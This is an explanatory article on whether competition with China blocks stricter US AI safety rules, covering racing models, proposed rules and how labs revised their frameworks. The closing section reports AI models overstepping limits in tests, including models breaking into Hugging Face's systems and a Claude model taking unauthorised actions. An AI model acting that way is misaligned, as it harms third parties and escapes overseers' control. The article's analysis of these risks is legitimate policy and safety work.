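# Competition with China as an obstacle to stricter AI safety regulation in the United States

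## What is the US-China AI race, and which safety rules are at stake?

The US-China AI race is the contest between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence and to have the rest of the world use it. In American debates about safety regulation, people often argue that a law that slows American developers but not Chinese ones would put China ahead, so the law should be light or should wait. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), President Donald Trump has answered calls for stronger regulation by claiming that it could let China overtake America, and he has repeatedly declared that the nation leading on AI "wins".

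The argument's strength depends on which race the speaker means and which safety rule they are discussing. People on all sides tend to leave both vague.

### Two strategies

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They are called frontier developers because they train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM).

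American companies mostly sell closed models, which stay on servers the companies control, in very large data centres full of advanced chips. Customers send requests over the internet and pay for the answers. Chinese companies mostly publish their models for anyone to download. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing does not assume the dominant AI power must own the most powerful model, and so favours systems that are cheap, open and easy to export. Low prices appeal to buyers in poorer markets. Munga (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes African developers choosing models based on cost, access and how much control they get, in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*.

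The 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly divides the race into three layers: computing power, the models companies train with it, and the applications people build on those models. According to the essay, China plans to tolerate being a year or two behind on models, spend a decade catching up on chips, and win on applications by putting good-enough AI into factories, robots and drones before America does. If that is right, Chinese planners could think China was winning even if the United States kept the best model for years.

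The contrast has exceptions, and it may be fading. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter asking policymakers not to restrict downloadable models too early. A Chinese commentary on the letter, Huxiu's *美国AI开放权重呼声升高，中国模型竞争力促成双轨战略* (2026), notes that Nvidia earns its money from hardware and gains whenever more people run their own models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said the United States needs more open models to counter China, ABC News reported in September.

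### Terms

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. More compute generally produces a better model, so people measure the American lead either in compute or in months. There is no exact conversion between the two, but Astral Codex Ten estimated that the US had ten times China's compute in 2025 and that this amounted to a lead of one to two years.

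Export controls are US limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They are the US government's main tool for slowing China's AI development, although smugglers evade them by moving chips through third countries.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. The copier collects these outputs by sending the other model many questions, which requires no break-in. American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American systems, and Beijing replies that Washington wants a "monopoly of the AI industry".

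An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. It usually isn't fully open source, because the developer withholds training information that an outsider would need to rebuild it. Open-weight models are hard to regulate because nobody can recall them after release, and users can often remove their safeguards. They trail the best closed models, but only by a little in some fields. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 British government estimate that the gap in cyber capabilities is four to seven months.

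Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes it as a spectrum in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). At one end, models do mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years at Anthropic and other AI companies. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would then build the next, with no human intervening or understanding what was going on. Amodei thinks AI may be able to do this soon and that no company should let it.

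Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on November 19, 2026. Public shareholders can sell when growth slows, which gives a listed company a reason unrelated to China to avoid delay.

### Three races

Talk of "the AI race" usually runs together three contests that have different competitors and different prizes.

AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and Anthropic and OpenAI would be rivals even if China had no AI industry. The fear is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety to avoid falling behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that commercial incentives push that way. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy each other's good safety practices to win staff and customers. One of his methods is to ask new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice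 made them choose Anthropic.

Countries compete in AI for economic and political influence, and judging by the two strategies, they have at least two goals, which are to have the most capable model and to have the most widely used one. A safety rule for frontier models could plausibly slow a country's progress toward the first goal. It would have much less effect on the second, because adoption depends mostly on price and ease of use. The rules that affect adoption are different ones, such as Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which put duties on the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI.

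Militaries are racing to put AI into drones, missile targeting and other weapons. An army with a second-best model can gain an advantage if it builds the model into its equipment sooner. Safety rules for frontier developers do not govern weapons, so they affect this race only when they delay or block a model that the armed forces want.

A federal law that binds every American developer equally leaves their competitive ranking roughly unchanged. A company that objects to such a law therefore has little basis for arguing that it would fall behind its American competitors, and has to point to foreign ones instead. That is probably part of why China figures so heavily in the debate.

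### A ladder of safety rules

The disputed rules are meant to prevent two kinds of harm that could be very large. One is misuse, where someone uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it.

The China argument is basically that safety rules would slow the US down, so it is weak against rules that cause little delay. The list below orders types of rules roughly from the least delay to the most, with a real law or proposal as an example of each.

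1. Publishing a safety framework. This is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require one from large developers, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, together with system cards, which are reports on the capabilities and risks of particular models. Staff can write all of this while training continues.

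2. Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft. It also sets up confidential channels for employees who raise concerns. These duties take up time mainly after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law is looser on this point, with a deadline of 15 days for serious security incidents, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported.

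3. Required testing. In June 2026 Amodei called on the government to go beyond Trump's executive order on AI and make tests compulsory for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In November he specified that government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, should run the tests. The delay depends on a detail that is easy to overlook: whether the developer must wait for the results before it releases the model.

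4. Outside audits. A test measures what a model can do, while a compliance audit checks whether the company is following the rules. Illinois is the first state to require one. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must hire an independent third party every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the revenue that brings a company under the rule. A more intrusive variant is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside the developer. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily.

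5. Government power to block a release or a training run. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. The draft also included preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. By the end of that month the talks had stalled. Amodei wants the power to cover training and use inside the company as well as commercial releases. Nobody can say in advance how much delay this rung would cause: perhaps none for a model that officials clear quickly, and no fixed limit for one that they refuse.

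6. Mandatory waiting periods. Amodei proposes that for an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer should not be allowed to use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The company could still sell the model in the meantime. The wait is a form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development, and its target is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has said it will try a voluntary version lasting 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported.

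7. A pause. The campaign group PauseAI asks mainly for an international halt under a treaty that China would also sign. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would go further and halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China turned out to be determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

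Some people think no measure short of halting AI development is enough. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down does not help much and the sensible thing is to stop the car.

American law falls far short of that. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on risk frameworks and incident reporting, and Illinois alone has added rules on audits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one core template, which should spare developers some duplicate work. Bills in Congress would set similar duties nationally. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), two Republican representatives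 announced one of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026 with Democratic support, and it covers risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting. Blocking powers and compulsory waiting periods exist only as proposals.

The delay does not increase evenly as rules get stricter. Astral Codex Ten estimates that rules like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and guesses that outside audits and chip location tracking would add another 1%. The first figure is rough because it relies on conversations with AI lab employees, but it would have to be far too low for these rules to look like a serious handicap.

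Lifland modelled a 60-to-90-day waiting period that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. It delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, applied throughout the same period, delayed them by about two and four weeks respectively. Postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, caused a delay of only two or three days, which Lifland suspects is slightly too low. These estimates come from one group's model and are very uncertain. Still, the difference between the last two results makes sense, because a waiting period holds up AI research each time a better model arrives, whereas a single late training run sets researchers back very little.

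## Why would competition lead developers and governments to cut safety?

Testing an AI model, fixing its faults and waiting for an auditor all take time, so a rival that skips these steps finishes sooner. A company or government that would be careful if it were alone may therefore skip them too, even when it knows that an accident would hurt it as much as anyone else. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this problem. These are more useful for identifying the conditions that make a race reckless than for estimating how dangerous AI is, because they usually take the level of danger as an assumption.

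### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

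A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. D is on the same scale as safety, so a follower can close a gap of 0.2 by giving up 0.2 of safety. The leader would like to be as careful as it can without losing first place, so it has to work out what the follower would do:

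- If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's safe win.
- If the follower overtakes, it has to cut its own safety to just under s − D. It then wins and can expect about s − D.
- Overtaking therefore pays if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

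| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the middle row, the leader picks 0.5. The follower then gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would overtake.

The follower never wins in this version of the model. All the danger comes from the leader, which drops precautions until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile for the follower.

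Both sides of the China debate can use this result. A larger lead increases safety, which supports holding China back with export controls, but so does lower enmity, which supports talking to Beijing. Halving enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. A single policy can also change both. If a measure doubled the American lead but also doubled Chinese enmity, the leader would be no safer than before.

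Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, but the leader's e drops out of the calculation, so only the follower's affects the result. Applied to the present race, this means American caution depends on how much Beijing would mind an American win. If Chinese planners care more about spreading cheap AI than about owning the most powerful model, as Osaji argues, e may be lower than Washington assumes, and the existing American lead would allow more safety.

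A larger lead does not always improve safety in later models, where the follower can also take risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A follower with no real chance of winning tends to wait. But a follower that is fairly capable and would hate to lose may gamble on technology it barely understands, and then the world can be safer if it catches up. Widening the lead is risky in that situation unless the gap becomes large enough for the follower to give up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result to justify helping either side. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since it is one of the few changes that never raises the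 risk in their model.

### Information and the number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also examined how risk changes when teams know less about each other. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, their formulas give the following risks.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
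| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest here because a team that learns it is in a close race has a reason to drop its precautions. That result would weaken the case for transparency rules, but it assumes that the team with the highest score always wins.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the race model. In this version, a state that is slightly ahead is only somewhat more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a number m, called decisiveness. With a performance lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Publishing everyone's capabilities leads states that are far apart to relax and states that are close to cut safety drastically. The second effect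 outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive, so in other races public information is safer than private information.

Secrecy can also lead a government to overestimate its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

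More rivals generally mean more danger. The racing model has an exception when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. Only weak teams then take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they shift some of it from safety to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each can expect a net loss from reaching AGI.

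### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who say that America must race because China will are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In a stag hunt, by contrast, named for hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to race.

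The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows that the same race can be either game, depending on the chance of disaster. In this example, a safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth −1, and a disaster is worth −9 to both sides. If both pause, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The tables below list the American payoff first in each cell.

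With a 5% chance of disaster, the race is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| US races | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

With a 20% chance of disaster, it is a stag hunt:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| US races | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

If the US races alone with a 5% chance of disaster, its expected payoff is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. That beats the 0 it would get from pausing, so it is tempted to break any agreement. At 20%, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so pausing is better. With these payoffs, racing alone stops being better than pausing when the chance of disaster reaches 10%. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would be 1%.

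The games have different implications for a treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control deal on AI would be "extremely unstable" because either side could easily break out and race ahead. The commentator Hunter Ash has argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good. Above the threshold, a country has no reason to cheat if it is confident the other side has paused, so the main difficulty is giving it that confidence.

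A stag hunt can still end in a race. If China races, racing too leaves the US better off by 0.95 in one table and 0.8 in the other. The size of the disaster doesn't affect these margins, because the US faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it joins in. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this a general result, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. That seems right for governments that assume the other side will race, but not for ones that could be persuaded otherwise.

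The switch to a stag hunt also requires both governments to believe that disaster is likely enough. Suppose Washington puts the chance of disaster at 20% and Beijing puts it at 2%. Beijing then wants to race whatever Washington does, and Washington, if it realises this, does better by racing too. Readers of the essay raised the related problem that some leaders may value winning far more than the example assumes, for instance because they hope advanced AI would save them from ageing and death.

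*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, but adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the hazard is low, the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study is a race. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt, and at high levels only pacing is. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm can then build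 a bigger lead before its rival responds.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's dilemma on different grounds, arguing that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. If American policy influences whether China races, Washington can't treat China's choice as fixed when making its own.

Governments may reason less carefully under pressure. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

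### How safety research can end up paying for speed

Better safety techniques do not always reduce the danger, because a developer that feels safer may respond by developing AI faster. Economists call this risk compensation.

Adding a new safety technique to the racing model is enough to make the leader cut its own precautions. Suppose the lead (D) is 0.2 and the enmity (e) is 0.4. The follower overtakes any leader whose safety exceeds D/e, so the leader's safety is 0.5. Researchers then publish a technique that gives every team 0.3 of safety without slowing it down. The leader would like to move up to 0.8, but the follower would still overtake it if its safety exceeded 0.5. The leader therefore drops 0.3 of the precautions that were slowing it down. All the benefit of the technique goes into speed, and the risk stays at 50%.

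With an enmity of 1, the same technique delivers its full benefit. The leader's safety starts at 0.2, and the follower has no precautions left to trade for speed. The leader therefore keeps its 0.2 and adds the free 0.3 from the technique, so the risk falls from 80% to 50%.

Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern in their richer model. In one example with fairly low enmity, states always deploy their most powerful technology if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. They use weaker versions or wait if the chance is above about 20%. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. Larger advances reduce the danger, as do advances in very hostile races, where states are already deploying the riskiest versions.

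*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three competing AI companies to estimate how much of the benefit of better safety research is lost when the companies respond by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But in the model they raise the share of their compute used for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain, so most of the benefit remained.

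Risk compensation can happen without a race, as *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* notes, but competition often makes it worse. Fudenberg and Koh found an opposing effect, which is that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that stay within the limits of safety knowledge can still advance quickly. But even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race in their model.

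### Why a national rule stops at the border

In the racing model, the leader's safety depends on the gap to its closest rival, which for a leading American company is often another American company. If the next American company is 0.05 behind, the best Chinese company is 0.4 behind, and enmity is 1 throughout, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.05, which means a 95% chance of disaster. The Chinese company does not affect this result because it is not the closest rival.

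If a law holds every American company to the same precautions, the gap that matters becomes the 0.4 lead over China. The law could raise safety to 0.4, lowering the risk to 60%, before a Chinese developer had any reason to try to overtake. A stricter law would start to endanger the lead. On this reasoning, the China argument applies only to rules above a certain strictness, and a good deal of regulation may fall below that threshold.

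Gan's model of three AI companies shows why they struggle to slow down on their own. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company wants a better chance at the commercial prize. It also keeps the full benefit of reaching the more advanced AI early but counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the rest falls on its competitors. In the model, the companies finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%, but if the limit could delay them by no more than a year, the risk would be 47%.

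If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the common limit achieves. Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies are asked to adopt safety controls and audits, but each can still choose its own speed, so in the model the accord does not slow the race.

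The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and many readers will probably find it too high. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the common limit still cuts it to about 4%. The exact figures deserve little trust. But a binding rule's advantage over one company's restraint doesn't depend on a strange choice of numbers, because competitors have less reason to hold back when the law doesn't bind them.

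No legislature governs both the United States and China, so Congress can choose the American row of the payoff tables but not the Chinese column. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a leading country and a follower six months behind, and found that the type of domestic rule matters a great deal if the follower keeps racing.

| What the leading country does | Risk of a global catastrophe |
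|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Caps the risk that its own AI may pose each month | 97% |
| Makes its researchers use older models | 87% |
| Limits research to 5% of compute and gives safety 25% | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% |
| Does the same, and the follower pauses too | 27% |

The cap and the older-model rule both make the leading country's AI safer. But they fail globally because they slow that country down late, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up. Amodei's proposed waiting period resembles the older-model rule and could have a similar timing problem, though it may behave differently from the version Gan tested.

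The last two rows are more encouraging for regulation, because a one-year pause by the leading country alone does almost as much good as a pause by both. The follower starts only six months behind but takes 12 months to catch up, because it has been learning from the leader and has less and less left to copy. A longer pause would let the follower take the lead.

However, these figures assume that whoever finishes first makes the whole world safe, for example by defending it against the other country's AI. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes its own development, the risk can be much higher. With a two-year pause by both countries, for example, it rises from 7% to 79%. The results of this kind of model therefore depend heavily on whether an American win would protect anyone from a Chinese accident, which nobody knows.

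### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat safety purely as a cost. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* uses the phrase "safety tax" for the performance that a developer gives up when it spends money on safety. But some safety work makes the product better. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a developer can make money by making its model more reliable, and competition then improves safety. Stafford and colleagues accept that the most competitive design is sometimes also the safest, but think trade-offs are common enough to study. Whether competition improves safety probably depends on the danger. Few customers will pay extra for a model that refuses to help make a biological weapon, and fewer still for tests of whether a future model might escape its developer's control.

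In the basic racing model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and it hurts everyone equally, but in reality a company in third place can also release something dangerous that harms its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races become more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each side relies on the other's caution and takes less care itself. But if every additional racer adds to the danger, there is less reason to join the race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that pausing can then be the best choice even against a rival that races, if the risk is high enough.

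Some accidents mainly hurt whoever causes them. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the American military's rapid switch to more advanced aircraft during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people. Such losses may give a country reason to be more careful, but their main results still held when they assumed that only the country responsible would suffer, because it could still win a prize by going faster.

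The basic racing model also represents all precautions as a single number, s, and assumes that each unit of s slows development by the same amount. Real precautions vary a lot in how much delay they cause. A developer under pressure would probably drop the slowest ones first and keep those that cause little delay, so a company could go on publishing thorough safety reports long after it had stopped waiting for test results.

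## Have AI companies loosened their safety commitments because of rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety frameworks, in April 2025 and February 2026 respectively, so that some precautions depend on what other developers do. Both cited rivals in explaining the change. Both companies still halted some training because of safety worries in the second half of 2026, only months after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to do so.

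### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, staff scored each model's danger in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act on its own, both with and without safeguards. "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed," OpenAI (2023) wrote, and it would stop developing any model that scored above "high" after safeguards. These rules had no exception for cases where a rival was less careful.

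The version of April 15, 2025 added one. If another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI announced, "we may adjust our requirements". The full clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, applies only once the company has rigorously confirmed that a rival has done this, and it sets three conditions:

- OpenAI must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
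- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back that up.

OpenAI's stated reason was that a careless release by another company would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This argument is about marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents very little.

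The argument works better for misuse than for loss of control. An AI system that escapes its developer's control is a new danger even if another has already escaped. OpenAI's first condition should rule out lower safeguards in that case, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition holds.

The third condition still allows standards to fall a long way, because OpenAI only has to keep them above those of the rival that triggered the clause. The least careful frontier developer therefore sets the minimum. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework focused on this clause.

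OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what safeguards other companies use, among other factors. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this routine judgment. Outsiders should be able to tell if OpenAI formally lowers its requirements, because it has to announce that, but they might never learn that a rival's model had changed the outcome of an ordinary release decision.

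### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones.

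Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, withdrew the commitment and made rivals central to the policy. The current version, 3.4 (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

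In places, Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ greatly from its own commitments. One threshold in its policy is an AI system that could replace the world-leading specialists needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic thinks any developer with such a system should be able to make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers about the most worrying threats.

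Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected a race, not because a particular rival had forced it to.

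Anthropic's public statements put more weight on current conditions. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

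Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that vary with the competition:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All its close rivals have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed to do so |
| One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
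| A close rival has weak safety measures | Nothing specific |

The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic gave the case in the last row as its reason for the rewrite. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in that case, and it revised the policy in April 2026 to make this clearer.

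This is close to how the leader behaves in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a developer takes as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic's first commitment ends when the company loses its lead.

The policy does make it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because others pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the decision. It must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. But these rules only require Anthropic to justify such decisions, while the old policy would have forbidden some of them, except as its footnote allowed.

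The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments. He preferred that Anthropic withdraw them openly rather than quietly break them later. He also said the company might already have been relying on its own judgment, in which case the new version changed its conduct less than it changed the policy's wording.

### Testing times and a resignation

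The Decoder noted that OpenAI's April 2025 framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The theory predicts this, since testing directly delays a release. However, a shorter review isn't always worse. The 2025 framework has automated tests for every covered model and reserves slower work, such as trials by human experts, for cases that seem to need it. Automation could save weeks without losing much, or it could miss dangers that only a patient expert would find, and we can't tell which happened from the length of a review alone.

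Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. In a post on X announcing his resignation, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he was worried about unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

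In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was concerned about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

Coxon gave up money to say this, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He was there for only four months and may not have seen the company's most important decisions. Still, he did not report that Anthropic had cut corners, though as a critic he had good reason to report it if he had seen it. His account is better evidence that competition changes how staff reason about risk than that Anthropic had already lowered its standards under pressure.

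Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (work on making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Amodei responded with the first of his essays calling for an industry-wide slowdown.

### When companies slowed down anyway

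Competition does not decide everything. Two leading developers voluntarily paused training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the British government's AI Security Institute.

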